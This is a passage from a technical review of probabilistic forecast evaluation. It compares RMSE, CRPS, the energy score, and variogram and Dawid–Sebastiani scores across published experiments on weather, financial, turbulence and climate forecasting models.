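| Overall distribution every day | 0.798 | 0 | 0 |

The point forecaster scores the same as a forecaster who knows nothing about the day, because miscalibration cancels all the benefit of knowing $\mu$. Discrimination differs from sharpness, because the first four forecasts have very different spreads but contain the same information. The decomposition also detects the alternating uniform forecasts that passed the other checks, since their miscalibration is 0.17 and their discrimination is zero. However, it can't distinguish the narrow forecast from the wide one, so a forecaster still needs the rank histogram or the spread–skill ratio to know which way to adjust the spread.

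Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly. If every forecast in the record is different, each has only one outcome, so recalibration replaces the forecast with that outcome and gets a perfect score of zero. Arnold and colleagues show this with one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from ECMWF's 52-member ensemble. The mean CRPS was 0.75 millimetres, and all of it counted as miscalibration under this method. Decomposing the Brier score at each threshold and adding up the results gave a miscalibration of 0.16, and an older method based on rank frequencies gave 0.08.

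Arnold and colleagues recommend recalibrating under the ordering rule used for the potential CRPS, so that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution. With an uncertainty of 1.21, this gives a miscalibration of 0.34 and a discrimination of 0.80. It guarantees that neither miscalibration nor discrimination is negative, which the rank-based method does not. Published miscalibration values are comparable only if the evaluators used the same recalibration method.

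In a study of four European airports, the raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Statistical correction improved the CRPS. Methods that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution discriminated better, while more flexible methods were better calibrated. Small differences in calibration or discrimination can be due to chance, and *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) develops tests for comparing them between forecasters.

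Waghmare and Ziegel explain that the decomposition holds for any proper score, so it holds for the energy score. If the outcome and the daily mean are normal vectors with proportional covariances, the calculation is much the same as in the table. Recalibration is again the difficult part. Two distributions on a line can often be ordered from lower to higher, but a forecast with more wind in the north and less in the south is neither higher nor lower than one with less in the north and more in the south. An evaluator could group similar forecasts, but the result would depend on the grouping. There seems to be no standard method for the energy score.

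A practical alternative is to decompose the CRPS of selected projections, such as each farm's output and the total. Each projection corresponds to one of the directions over which the energy score averages. The results apply only to the chosen directions, so this approach can miss a fault in the dependence structure that shows up only in other directions.

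## Experiments with deterministic and probabilistic forecasters

In theory, adding the right uncertainty to a point forecast leaves its RMSE unchanged and, for normal outcomes, lowers its expected energy score by 29%. Gneiting and co-authors made such a comparison in their 2008 study of surface-wind ensembles. The cleanest experiments give both forecasters the same central value every time, so a difference in score can't come from a difference in point error.

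### The same mean with and without a distribution

Madhusudhanan, Klötergens and colleagues (2026), in *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, build a probabilistic forecast with the same mean as a deterministic one. They first train a deterministic neural network, SimpleTM, on squared error and freeze it. They then train a second network, a normalizing flow, to learn the distribution of SimpleTM's errors. A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns draws $u$ from a normal distribution into draws from a more complicated one. They allow only odd functions, for which $f(-u)=-f(u)$. Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, so are $f(u)$ and $-f(u)$, and the added errors average exactly zero. The mean of the finished forecast is therefore SimpleTM's forecast, and its RMSE is the same.

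Madhusudhanan and colleagues compare this odd flow with three other forecasters. One keeps SimpleTM's forecast as the mean and adds a normal distribution with a learned variance. Another also uses a normal distribution, but learns its mean and variance together. The third, K²VAE, is a generative network that produces samples. Each forecast covers 336 time steps, either for seven series recorded every 15 minutes at an electricity transformer or for eight daily exchange rates. They compute the energy score from 100 samples, treating all steps and series as one long vector, and then divide it by the number of steps. They measure point error as the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes, and don't report RMSE.

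| Data | Forecaster | Point error | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Normal, trained jointly | 0.349 | 0.330 | 0.383 |
| Transformer | K²VAE | 0.339 | 0.270 | 0.308 |
| Transformer | Fixed mean, normal | 0.314 | 0.249 | 0.300 |
| Transformer | Fixed mean, odd flow | 0.314 | 0.246 | 0.293 |
| Exchange rates | Normal, trained jointly | 0.056 | 0.0399 | 0.0065 |
| Exchange rates | K²VAE | 0.055 | 0.0519 | 0.0082 |
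| Exchange rates | Fixed mean, normal | 0.051 | 0.0391 | 0.0064 |
| Exchange rates | Fixed mean, odd flow | 0.051 | 0.0382 | 0.0064 |

The table has no row for SimpleTM alone, but the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. The size of the published CRPS values suggests that they were divided by the average absolute outcome, as the point errors were. If so, SimpleTM alone has a CRPS of 0.314 on the transformer data, 28% above the odd flow's 0.246, and its CRPS is about a third higher than the odd flow's on the exchange rates. Both gaps are somewhat smaller than the 41% expected for an ideal normal forecast, which is plausible because the learned distributions are not ideal.

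The two forecasters with a fixed mean have exactly the same point error. Replacing the normal distribution with the more flexible flow improves the energy score by only 2% on the transformer data and does not measurably improve it on the exchange rates. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having a reasonable spread at all. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which even half the true spread gave most of the improvement over a point forecast.

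The point errors of the jointly trained normal forecast and K²VAE differ by only 3% on the transformer data and 2% on the exchange rates, but K²VAE's energy score is 20% lower on the transformer data and 26% higher on the exchange rates. On the exchange rates, K²VAE's CRPS is 0.052 and its point error is 0.055, so its distribution scored barely better than its central value alone would have. A normal forecast with the right mean would improve so little on its point error only if its stated spread were less than a tenth of the true spread or about two and a half times the true spread.

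Training the mean and variance together also made the mean worse. Madhusudhanan and colleagues attribute this to the logarithmic score, which they used for training. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the derivative of that score with respect to $\mu$ is

$$\frac{\mu-y}{\sigma^2}.$$

An error therefore has little effect on the predicted mean where the predicted spread is large, so training mainly fits the parts of the data that are easy to predict. The CRPS has a weaker version of the same tendency. Its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is $2\Phi\bigl((\mu-y)/\sigma\bigr)-1$, which shrinks like $1/\sigma$ instead of $1/\sigma^2$ for small errors and is close to 1 or −1 for large errors, regardless of the spread.

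On a third dataset, hourly solar power from 137 series, the ranking depends on the measure. K²VAE has a point error of 0.531 and a CRPS of 0.413, both better than the odd flow's 0.583 and 0.456, but its energy score is worse, at 49.1 against 48.2. Madhusudhanan and colleagues read this as evidence that their flow describes the joint distribution better. That seems doubtful, because the flow treats the errors at different hours and in different series as independent. K²VAE's energy score also varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.9, so the difference could be due to chance.

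### Daily changes in Treasury yields

*Tail Instability and Scale Control in Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Mohanty, 2026) scores forecasts of daily changes in the interest rates on United States government debt. Each outcome is a vector of eleven changes, for maturities from one month to thirty years. The forecasts cover five periods of 60 trading days, including the early financial crisis of 2008 and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. To put the maturities on one scale, Mohanty divides each change by the standard deviation of that maturity's changes in earlier data.

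The simplest point forecast is the average past change, which is almost zero. A probabilistic counterpart is the normal distribution fitted to all past changes since 1961. Historical simulation instead draws samples from the 252 changes before each period, roughly one year of trading. In the table below, the standardized RMSE is the square root of Mohanty's mean squared error per maturity, and a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

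| Forecaster | RMSE, standardized | RMSE, basis points | Coverage of 90% intervals | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average past change (point forecast) | 0.793 | 6.28 | – | not given |
| Normal distribution of past changes | 0.793 | 6.28 | 94.2% | 1.627 |
| Historical simulation | 0.795 | 6.30 | 85.6% | 1.504 |
| Linear model of recent changes, normal errors | 0.813 | 6.46 | 93.8% | 1.650 |
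| Neural network with a normalizing flow | 0.821 | 6.49 | 84.0% | 1.513 |

The point forecast and the normal distribution have the same RMSE because they have the same mean. Mohanty gives no energy score for the point forecast, so the comparison is incomplete. That score would be the average length of the vector of standardized errors. It can't exceed the root of the mean squared length, √(11 × 0.6284) = 2.63, but the mean squared length doesn't determine how far below this limit it lies.

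Among the probabilistic forecasters, historical simulation has a slightly higher RMSE than the normal distribution, but its energy score is 8% lower. The neural network has the highest RMSE in the table, but its energy score is 7% lower than the normal distribution's. The intervals from these two methods are about 1.9 standard deviations wide on average, compared with 3.3 for the normal distribution. Both use recent data to set the spread, so they can follow changes from calm to turbulent markets. The normal distribution hardly changes from one decade to the next.

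The normal distribution's spread was about 1.26 times its RMSE over all five periods combined. If that ratio had been the same every day, it would have worsened the energy score by only about 1.5%. The rest of the gap probably comes from using nearly the same spread in all periods and from a shape that fits the changes poorly, neither of which affects the RMSE.

Mohanty reports that a more stable version of the flow scored 0.007 worse than historical simulation, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.031 to 0.041, so 300 days are not enough to separate the two. The gap of 0.12 between historical simulation and the normal distribution is much larger, but Mohanty gives no interval for it.

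### A failure that RMSE shows and the energy score misses

Mohanty also tested two flows on 60 new trading days, from April to July 2026, without retraining them. Each produced 10,000 samples a day. One flow had a fault that occasionally multiplied a sample by a huge factor, and its largest value was 34 million standard deviations. The other had tighter limits on how far it could stretch its input, and its values never exceeded 15 standard deviations.

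| | Faulty flow | Stable flow |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the sample mean, standardized | 184 | 0.58 |
| RMSE of the network's own central forecast | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mean CRPS | 0.302 | 0.298 |
| Energy score | 1.161 | 1.165 |

The RMSE of the sample mean is about 300 times higher for the faulty flow, yet its energy score is slightly better. The earlier calculation for a stray member explains this. One sample among $M$ at a great distance $D$ adds only about $D/M^2$ to the plug-in energy score, but it moves the mean by $D/M$ and adds about $D^2/M^2$ to its squared error. If one sample in 10,000 is at a distance of 34 million, the mean moves by 3,400 and the energy score rises by 0.34, or 0.006 when averaged over 60 days. Mohanty also estimated the energy score from only 1,000 samples a day, which may have excluded many of the extreme values. The average logarithmic score also favoured the faulty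 flow.

This insensitivity is harmless for a user who only needs medians and 90% intervals, since a few extreme samples barely change them. It matters a great deal to users who average over scenarios, such as a bank valuing a portfolio. They should check the RMSE of the sample mean as well as the energy score, and look at the largest samples.

### One network sampled with and without noise

In its turbulence experiments, *Benchmarking Stochastic Interpolants for Modeling Physical Systems* (Zhou, Wikner and colleagues, 2026) compares several generative models with the same network architecture and training budget. One test system is a two-dimensional fluid driven by a regular pattern of forces. The models predict it for 100 steps on a 160 by 160 grid, using each prediction as the starting state for the next.

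Zhou and colleagues' main model, a stochastic interpolant, learns to move gradually from the current state of the fluid to the next one. When making a prediction, the user can add random noise along the way or leave it out, without retraining the network. Repeated runs give different samples with noise but the same answer without it, so the noise-free version is a deterministic forecaster. Zhou and colleagues compare both versions with flow matching and denoising diffusion, which start each prediction from pure noise. They report the CRPS at single grid points and no energy score. The errors below are RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the true field.

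| Model | Error of one run | Error of the mean of 8 runs | Spread–skill ratio | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolant without noise | 0.391 | 0.391 | – | 0.948 |
| Flow matching | 0.435 | 0.388 | 0.39 | 0.754 |
| Denoising diffusion | 0.539 | 0.413 | 0.94 | 0.707 |
| Interpolant with noise | 0.441 | 0.329 | 0.99 | 0.543 |

Adding noise to the interpolant raises the error of a single run by 13%, so an evaluator who compared only single runs would choose the version without noise. But the CRPS without noise is 75% higher than with noise. Part of this gap comes from a better central forecast, since the error of the noise-free run is 1.19 times that of the mean of eight noisy runs. Dividing 1.75 by 1.19 leaves 1.47, close to the theoretical factor of √2 for issuing a mean instead of a full normal distribution.

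The flow matching ensemble mean and the noise-free interpolant have nearly the same RMSE, at 0.388 and 0.391. The CRPS is 0.754 for the flow matching ensemble and 0.948 for the interpolant, a ratio of 1.26. The ratio is below √2 because the ensemble has only about 0.39 times the right spread. The formula for a wrong spread then gives a point forecast a CRPS 26% higher than the ensemble's. This close agreement with the observed ratio is partly luck, because the CRPS of flow matching varied by about 7% between training runs.

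Denoising diffusion has a higher RMSE than flow matching (0.413 against 0.388) but a lower CRPS, because its spread matches its errors almost exactly.

Averaging eight samples lowered the error by 11% for flow matching, 23% for denoising diffusion and 25% for the interpolant with noise. Leith's formula gives a 25% reduction for eight members of a reliable ensemble. The reductions were larger for models with higher spread–skill ratios, because averaging removes less error when the samples are similar.

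Zhou and colleagues conclude that sampling without noise tends to lower the error of a single forecast but also smooths it, and that noise restores the fine structure. For this fluid, however, the distribution of energy across length scales was about equally accurate with and without noise. A difference at the smallest scales would have been hard to detect, because the network works on a compressed version of the flow and the compression alone accounts for nearly all of the error there.

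### Why training on squared error removes spread

All these experiments score finished forecasts. Developers also train models to minimise RMSE or the energy score, and the choice affects how the model behaves. Brolly proves that training on squared error over long forecasts favours models whose variability dies out.

Start a model from a known state and let it run $m$ steps. Given that starting state, let $\tilde\mu_m$ and $\tilde s_m^2$ be the mean and total variance of the model's forecast, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ those of the true outcome. The true outcome is uncertain because the model's grid is too coarse to show everything that influences it. The expected squared error is then

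$$E\lVert\tilde\mu_m-\mu_m\rVert^2+E\,\tilde s_m^2+E\,\sigma_m^2.$$

There is no covariance term because the model's random numbers are independent of the details that the coarse grid leaves out. The last term doesn't depend on the model, and the middle term is smallest when the model has no spread. In a chaotic system, the starting state matters less as $m$ grows, so $\mu_m$ approaches the system's long-run average. The best long-range forecast is then that average state.

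A deterministic model produces only one forecast from each initial state, so the middle term is already zero. The remaining term penalizes every departure from the average state. By Leith's argument, a perfectly realistic forecast at long lead times has twice the squared error of a forecast of the average state, so training favors damping. The same network computes every step, so damping that lowers the error at 30 days also weakens the flow at one day.

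Brolly shows that replacing squared error with straight-line distance, or with any other measure that compares one forecast state with one outcome, leads to the same collapse. The model settles on whichever fixed state has the lowest expected error. Adding a penalty for a wrong amount of fine detail can change which fixed state is best, perhaps to a more realistic-looking one, but the best long-range forecast is still a single state.

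Under the energy score, the long-range part of the training target is a constant plus half the squared energy distance between the model's distribution and the system's long-run distribution. This part is smallest when the model varies exactly as much as the system does. The proof assumes that both the true and the modelled forecasts converge to a limiting distribution. Both results concern infinitely long forecasts, but real training uses finite ones, so experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

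### Brolly's turbulence experiment

Brolly simulated an idealized two-layer ocean in a square 1,000 kilometres wide. The detailed simulation used a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, and the forecasting model used 64 by 64. A grid that coarse can't represent small eddies, so a neural network added a correction for their effect, called a closure, every two hours of simulated time. In the stochastic version, the network also received a field of random numbers at every step. The deterministic version was identical except that it lacked this input.

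A 100-year simulation provided 438,000 states for training, and a separate 100 years provided data for validation. During training, the model started from a true state and ran for a window lasting from two hours to 100 days. The training loss was the energy score averaged over the window, computed with four ensemble members for the stochastic network. For the deterministic network, this loss is a distance rather than a squared error, so the experiment tests the broader version of the theory, which covers any comparison with a single outcome.

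Each model made 30-day forecasts for validation, with 20 members for the stochastic versions. The stochastic model had clearly better energy scores than the deterministic one at every lead time from one to 30 days. Both did better than the coarse model without a closure.

Brolly doesn't report RMSE, so it is unclear from these scores how much of the advantage comes from describing uncertainty and how much from a better central forecast. Even if its forecast were as good as the ensemble mean, a deterministic model should score worse than an ensemble with roughly the right spread. Reporting the RMSE of the ensemble mean would have helped to separate the two effects, as would scoring an ensemble made by adding past errors to the deterministic forecast.

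The long simulations avoid this problem because they test a single run of each model. Brolly simulated 100 years with each model and compared its kinetic energy at different length scales with the truth. The error is the average squared logarithm of the ratio of modelled to true energy. Taking the square root and undoing the logarithm converts this to a typical percentage error.

| Model | Spectrum error | Typical error in energy at one scale |
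|---|---|---|
| No closure | 0.229 | 61% |
| Deterministic closure | 0.056 | 27% |
| Stochastic closure | 0.0037 | 6% |

The table uses the best training window for each closure, which was about 24 days for the deterministic one. Longer windows made its flow too smooth, as the theory predicts, and even with the best window the flow had too little energy at scales below about 25 kilometres. The stochastic closure improved as the window grew, then levelled off.

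Random input alone did not keep the closures stable. Stochastic closures trained on windows shorter than two days became unstable during the 100-year run, as did deterministic closures trained on windows shorter than four days. A network trained on single steps is not exposed during training to the effects of its own small errors.

Brolly attributes the improvement solely to the probabilistic training target, since the networks have the same structure. But the experiment changed both the random input and the spread term in the score. Their effects are hard to separate, because training a network only on distance to the outcome would tend to make it ignore the random numbers. The experiment supports using both together, but it tested only one idealized system.

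### A climate emulator trained on the energy score

Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, trained a network to imitate a French climate model so that researchers could explore more emission scenarios with little computation. The network predicts the monthly state of the atmosphere and upper ocean up to 2100. They trained it with the fair energy score, using three ensemble members, and another score for differences between nearby places. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor, about as long as for a deterministic version.

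The first attempt split the task between a deterministic network for the mean and a generative one for the remaining variation. The generative network concentrated on short-term variation and destroyed the long-term warming that the deterministic network had learned. Adding a distribution to an existing point forecast therefore doesn't always preserve the mean when each forecast becomes the input for the next one.

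One experiment varied the share of training steps in which the network saw all its inputs, such as greenhouse gases and aerosols, rather than having some of them hidden. As that share rose from 40% to 100%, the RMSE of surface temperature on an emission scenario left out of training fell from 1.23 to 0.98 kelvin, and the ensemble spread fell from 0.56 to 0.35 kelvin. The spread dropped from 45% of the RMSE to 35%, so the ensemble became more overconfident relative to its errors even though its RMSE improved.

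This evidence is weak, however, because training runs that differed only in their random starting values had RMSEs up to 22% apart, about as large as the whole improvement. There was also only one climate model run to compare with, and the RMSE includes that run's natural variation, which no emulator could predict.

Clyne and colleagues compare the finished emulator with MESMER-M, a statistical emulator of land temperature. Again the two are close in RMSE but far apart in spread:

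| Scenario | Emulator | RMSE (K) | Ensemble spread (K) | Year-to-year variability (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate emissions | Energy-score network | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.62 (0.63) |
| Moderate emissions | MESMER-M | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.77 (0.63) |
| Emissions rise, then fall | Energy-score network | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.61 (0.52) |
| Emissions rise, then fall | MESMER-M | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 (0.52) |

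MESMER-M received the climate model's own annual mean temperatures as input, which helped lower its RMSE. Its members share this input, which may also be why they differ so little from each other. The forecasters compared by RMSE therefore had different information, and MESMER-M's small spread isn't necessarily a fault.

The result of a further test seems to contradict Brolly's. Clyne and colleagues suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide concentration and held it there. In the climate model, temperature then rises quickly at first and more slowly afterwards, as the ocean warms. A deterministic network trained on squared error reproduced the slow rise, predicting 3.5 kelvin of warming between the first five years and years 76 to 80, although it underestimated the total warming. The network trained on the energy score had the same architecture, but its predicted temperature rose almost to its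 final value within five years and then by only another 0.98 kelvin.

Clyne and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the energy score pushes the network towards the climate that the current carbon dioxide level would eventually produce, instead of one that lags behind it. The score itself doesn't favour such a jump, since the true distribution, including the lag, has the best expected score. The short training forecasts are a likelier weakness. They covered only four monthly steps, and the slow warming of the ocean hardly affects any score over four months. That alone wouldn't explain why the deterministic network did better, so the difference between the two targets remains unexplained. The experiment lies far outside the training data, but it shows that a strictly proper training score doesn't guarantee a realistic response to new conditions.

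### When RMSE and the energy score agree

The two measures don't always disagree. Stevenson and colleagues, in the ThousandWorlds benchmark on the climates of distant planets, found that two probabilistic models ranked much the same by RMSE and by energy score. The formula for a wrong spread shows when to expect this. For normal errors that average to zero, and with $s$ as the ratio of spread to RMSE, it makes the expected energy score proportional to

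$$\mathrm{RMSE}\cdot\Bigl(\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}-s\Bigr).$$

If two forecasters have the same $s$, their energy scores are in the same proportion as their RMSEs, whether or not the forecasters are well calibrated. The two measures will rank two models the same way even if both models state half the right spread, so agreement between the measures isn't evidence that either model describes its uncertainty well.

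If the spreads differ, the ranking depends on whether the difference in spread or the difference in RMSE has the larger effect on the energy score. A spread between 0.8 and 1.25 times the right one raises the score by at most 1.4%, so an RMSE advantage of 2% decides the ranking between two models in that range. To tie with a forecaster who states the right spread, one who states half of it needs an RMSE about 7% lower, and a deterministic forecaster needs one 29% lower. Modern ensemble models often have roughly the right spread, so the energy score will mostly rank them by the accuracy of their means.

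Madhusudhanan and colleagues replaced SimpleTM with another deterministic network, iTransformer, and kept the settings of the flow that adds the distribution. SimpleTM had lower point error and CRPS on the transformer data, while iTransformer was better on both measures on the exchange rates. In all four combinations of dataset and forecast length, the two measures ranked the networks the same way, because the method of adding uncertainty was the same.

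The formula also predicts the disagreement in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Flow matching had an RMSE 6% lower than denoising diffusion, but its small spread should raise its CRPS by about 12%. Denoising diffusion should therefore have a CRPS about 5% lower, and the measured difference was 6%. The formula fits the Treasury forecasts less well because the right spread changed from one period to the next, which a single value of $s$ can't capture. When some forecasters follow such changes and others don't, an evaluator can't tell from average spread alone whether the two measures will agree.

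## How well the energy score detects wrong dependence

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected energy score, but its advantage may be too small to detect in a few hundred cases. Pinson and Tastu argue that when forecasts differ only in their dependence structure, the energy score has little of what they call discrimination ability, the ability to separate forecasts of different quality by a clear margin.

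### A ceiling of 7.4%, and its conditions

Pinson and Tastu simulated outcomes consisting of two normal quantities with equal variances and a correlation $\rho$. They compared an ideal forecaster, who issues the true distribution, with one who gets either the mean, the variance or the correlation wrong. For each of 1,000 outcomes, they scored each forecast using 1,000 draws from it. They then expressed the difference between the two forecasters' average scores as a percentage of the ideal forecaster's score.

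In the most extreme correlation error they considered, the two quantities are always equal, but the forecaster treats them as independent. The calculation below assumes that both have a standard deviation of 1.

1. Under the true distribution, all vectors lie on the diagonal. Two draws are $\sqrt2\,|x-x'|$ apart, which averages 1.596, so the ideal score is half of that, 0.798.
2. The difference between an outcome and a draw from the independent forecast has variance 3 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Its mean length is 1.743.
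3. Two draws from the independent forecast are 1.772 apart on average. The forecast's score is therefore 1.743 − 0.886 = 0.857, which is 7.4% above the ideal.

For $n$ quantities that are always equal, Pinson and Tastu derive an exact formula with hypergeometric functions. When $n$ is large, a shortcut gives its limit. If the outcome is $(y,\dots,y)$, the squared distance to a draw from the independent forecast is close to $n(1+y^2)$, and the squared distance between two draws is close to $2n$. The expected score is then about

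$$\sqrt n\,\Bigl(E\sqrt{1+y^2}-\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\Bigr)\approx0.647\sqrt n,$$

compared with $\sqrt{n/\pi}\approx0.564\sqrt n$ for the ideal forecast. So even with thousands of coordinates, ignoring perfect correlation worsens the score by less than 15%.

Real correlations are rarely perfect, and errors in weaker correlations affect the energy score less. Pinson and Tastu read from their plot that forecasting a correlation of 0.8 as 0.4 worsens the energy score by less than 2%, and the exact value is 1.0%.

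| True correlation | Forecast correlation | Increase in expected energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.4% |
| 1 | −1 | 22.1% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | 10.2% |

Pinson and Tastu call 7.4% an upper bound, but they only tried forecast correlations between 0 and 1. A forecast with the wrong sign of correlation can lose up to three times as much, about 22%. The loss is also 22% for any even number of equal quantities when the forecast reverses the sign of half of them. The bound also assumes normal quantities. For the two wind farms that each produce +1 or −1 and always move together, the independent forecast scored 0.85 and the correct one 0.71, a loss of 21%. The 7.4% figure is therefore best read as the loss from ignoring dependence between two normal quantities.

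### Comparing errors of equal size

Pinson and Tastu also conclude that the energy score is about 50 times more sensitive to the mean than to the variance. This factor depends on the errors they chose to plot. Their errors in the mean extend to about 15 standard deviations in both coordinates, where the score is more than 20 times the ideal one. A forecaster would notice errors that large without a score. Their errors in the variance extend to 11 times the true value, which raises the score by 58%.

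For a fairer comparison, Ziel and Berk chose wrong forecasts that are equally bad under the logarithmic score, each with an expected score 0.35 above the ideal forecast's. The true distribution is that of two standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.71. The table adds the exact increase in the expected energy score.

| Error in the forecast | Increase in expected energy score |
|---|---|
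| Both means too high by 0.77 | 26.7% |
| One mean too high by 0.32, the other too low by 0.32 | 7.1% |
| Variances 2.63 times the truth | 7.3% |
| Variances 0.48 times the truth | 2.7% |
| Correlation of 0 | 2.1% |
| Correlation of 0.89 | 0.4% |

The energy score penalises errors in the mean most, but it penalises ignoring the correlation almost as much as halving the variances. It penalises overstating the correlation least. The logarithmic score penalises this error as heavily as the others, because the forecast gives very low density to outcomes slightly off the diagonal. The energy score rewards probability placed near the outcome, so its penalty is much smaller.

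### The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores

The energy score's weakness led Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, to propose a score based on differences between coordinates:

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p-E|X_i-X_j|^p\bigr)^2.$$

The evaluator chooses the weights $w_{ij}$ and the exponent $p$, usually 0.5, 1 or 2. Geostatisticians call the average of such differences a variogram and use it to describe how similar nearby places are. Scheuerer and Hamill found that this variogram score distinguished correct from incorrect correlations more clearly than the energy score did, both in simulations and in a case study of wind speeds at five wind parks in Colorado.

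Each term is the squared error of a forecast mean, where the quantity being forecast is $|y_i-y_j|^p$. The variogram score is therefore proper for the same reason as mean squared error, and it isn't strictly proper for the same reason either. It depends on the forecast only through the means of these differences, which leaves several faults undetected:

- If a forecaster adds 10 metres per second to the wind at every site, all differences and the score stay the same.
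- Errors in spread and correlation can cancel. Suppose two normal quantities have variance 1 and correlation 0.5. A forecast with variances of 0.5 and no correlation gives their difference the right distribution, so it gets the same variogram score as the truth. Its energy score is 3% worse.
- A point forecast can match the ideal forecast. Two independent standard normal quantities differ by 1.13 on average. With $p=1$, the point forecast (1.13, 0) gets the same variogram score as the true distribution on every occasion, while its expected energy score is 83% worse.

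The last example shows why the variogram score is unsuitable on its own for comparing deterministic and probabilistic forecasters. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025), which studies temperature and wind gusts at weather stations, also warns that the variogram score can miss simple biases, and reports it alongside the energy score.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses the forecast's mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

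$$\mathrm{DSS}(F,y)=\log\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

For a normal forecast, the Dawid–Sebastiani score is twice the logarithmic score, apart from a constant. It is proper for other forecasts too, but it can't distinguish between two distributions with the same mean and covariance. It requires an invertible covariance matrix, so it is undefined for a point forecast or an ensemble with no more members than coordinates.

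### Is the difference detectable?

Ziel and Berk object to measuring discrimination by the percentage increase in a score. They repeated Pinson and Tastu's simulation with 16,384 draws per forecast and 512 outcomes. When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score rose by 5%, the variogram score by about 25% and the Dawid–Sebastiani score by about 175%. This does not by itself mean that the Dawid–Sebastiani score is 35 times as sensitive as the energy score.

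But percentages depend on constants that don't affect how forecasts compare. By exact calculation, this error raises the expected Dawid–Sebastiani score by 169%. Halving that score and adding back the constant it omits gives the logarithmic score, whose expected value the same error raises by only 36%. The two scores rank all normal forecasts identically and provide the same evidence.

Ziel and Berk therefore ask whether a Diebold–Mariano test, which compares the average difference in scores with its standard error, would detect the wrong forecast. The energy score does well by that measure. When the true correlation was 0, its test statistic reached about 4 once the forecast correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5. The statistic reached that level at 0.4 or −0.4 with the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is designed for normal distributions, and at 0.6 or −0.5 with the variogram score.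 Forecasting 0.4 instead of 0 worsens the expected energy score by only 0.5%, but 512 cases were enough to detect the error clearly because the difference in scores varies little from case to case.

They ran the same test on the six errors of equal size, with 256 outcomes and 64 repetitions. The energy score's average statistics ranged from about 3 to 8, so it detected all six. The Dawid–Sebastiani score's ranged from 5 to 9. The variogram score's ranged from 3 to 9 for errors in variance and correlation, but it did not detect the errors in the mean. Since the statistic grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, the energy score's lowest average would still reach 2 with roughly 115 outcomes.

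Another of their experiments uses outcomes that are far from normally distributed. A household takes a shower at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, and its electricity use peaks at that hour. The simulation draws standard normal noise for each of the three hours and adds 5 to one of them, chosen at random. One of the wrong forecasts has the right marginals but makes the peaks independent, so it predicts no shower on 30% of days and three showers on 4%. Another is a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance. With only 32 outcomes, the energy score's average statistics ranged from about 4 to 14 across the seven wrong forecasts. The variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores each failed to detect some of them.

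These results contradict the claim that the energy score can't detect wrong dependence, but Ziel and Berk obtained them under favourable conditions, comparing each wrong forecast with the exact truth and using thousands of draws. In the shower example, they found 16 draws far too few for most of the wrong forecasts. Three of them needed about a thousand draws before the test statistic stabilised, and for the two hardest even 16,384 may have been too few. The weather studies they cite used ensembles of 8 to 51 members. Small ensembles add noise to every score, which can hide a difference of 1%, as Pinson and Tastu also warned.

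### Scores that separate marginals from dependence

A more direct approach is to remove the marginals before scoring the dependence. Replacing each coordinate by its cumulative probability makes every marginal uniform between 0 and 1. The joint distribution of these probabilities is called the copula, and for continuous quantities it fully describes the dependence. Ziel and Berk propose multiplying an average of the coordinates' CRPS values by an energy score for the copula.

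In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, the combined score rose by 12% and the energy score by 5%. This makes the combined score seem more sensitive, but its test statistics for the six errors of equal size were about 2 to 5, lower than the energy score's, so it is less sensitive by that test.

Computing the outcome's position in the copula requires the true marginals, which nobody knows. If the evaluator uses the forecast's marginals instead, a forecast with too much spread places most outcomes near the middle of the range and can get a better copula score than the true distribution. Ziel and Berk avoid this by ranking each coordinate's values across all cases and using the ranks, but then a single case cannot be scored alone.

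Roordink and Hess, in *Scoring rule nets*, propose a score that uses conditional distributions. For two quantities, it adds the CRPS of the first to the CRPS of the second given the observed value of the first. If the true correlation is 0.8 and the forecast says 0.4, this conditional CRPS rises by 8% and the energy score by 1%. Roordink and Hess also found the conditional CRPS more sensitive to correlation in a small experiment modelled on Pinson and Tastu's. But they compared increases in the scores rather than test results, so Ziel and Berk's objection applies. The score also requires a formula for the conditional distribution, because an ensemble will rarely contain a member whose first coordinate equals the observed value.

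Changing the exponent $\beta$ of the energy score may help without a new kind of score. Stock (2022), in *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules*, compared exponents between 0 and 2 with Diebold–Mariano tests. The energy score discriminated best overall among the three established scores, and smaller exponents typically improved it. This fits the formula with characteristic functions, in which a smaller exponent puts more weight on fine detail. Stock therefore studied a scaled limit of the energy score as $\beta$ approaches zero. Subtracting ½ from the score and dividing by $\beta$ gives such a limit:

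$$E\log\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12E\log\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

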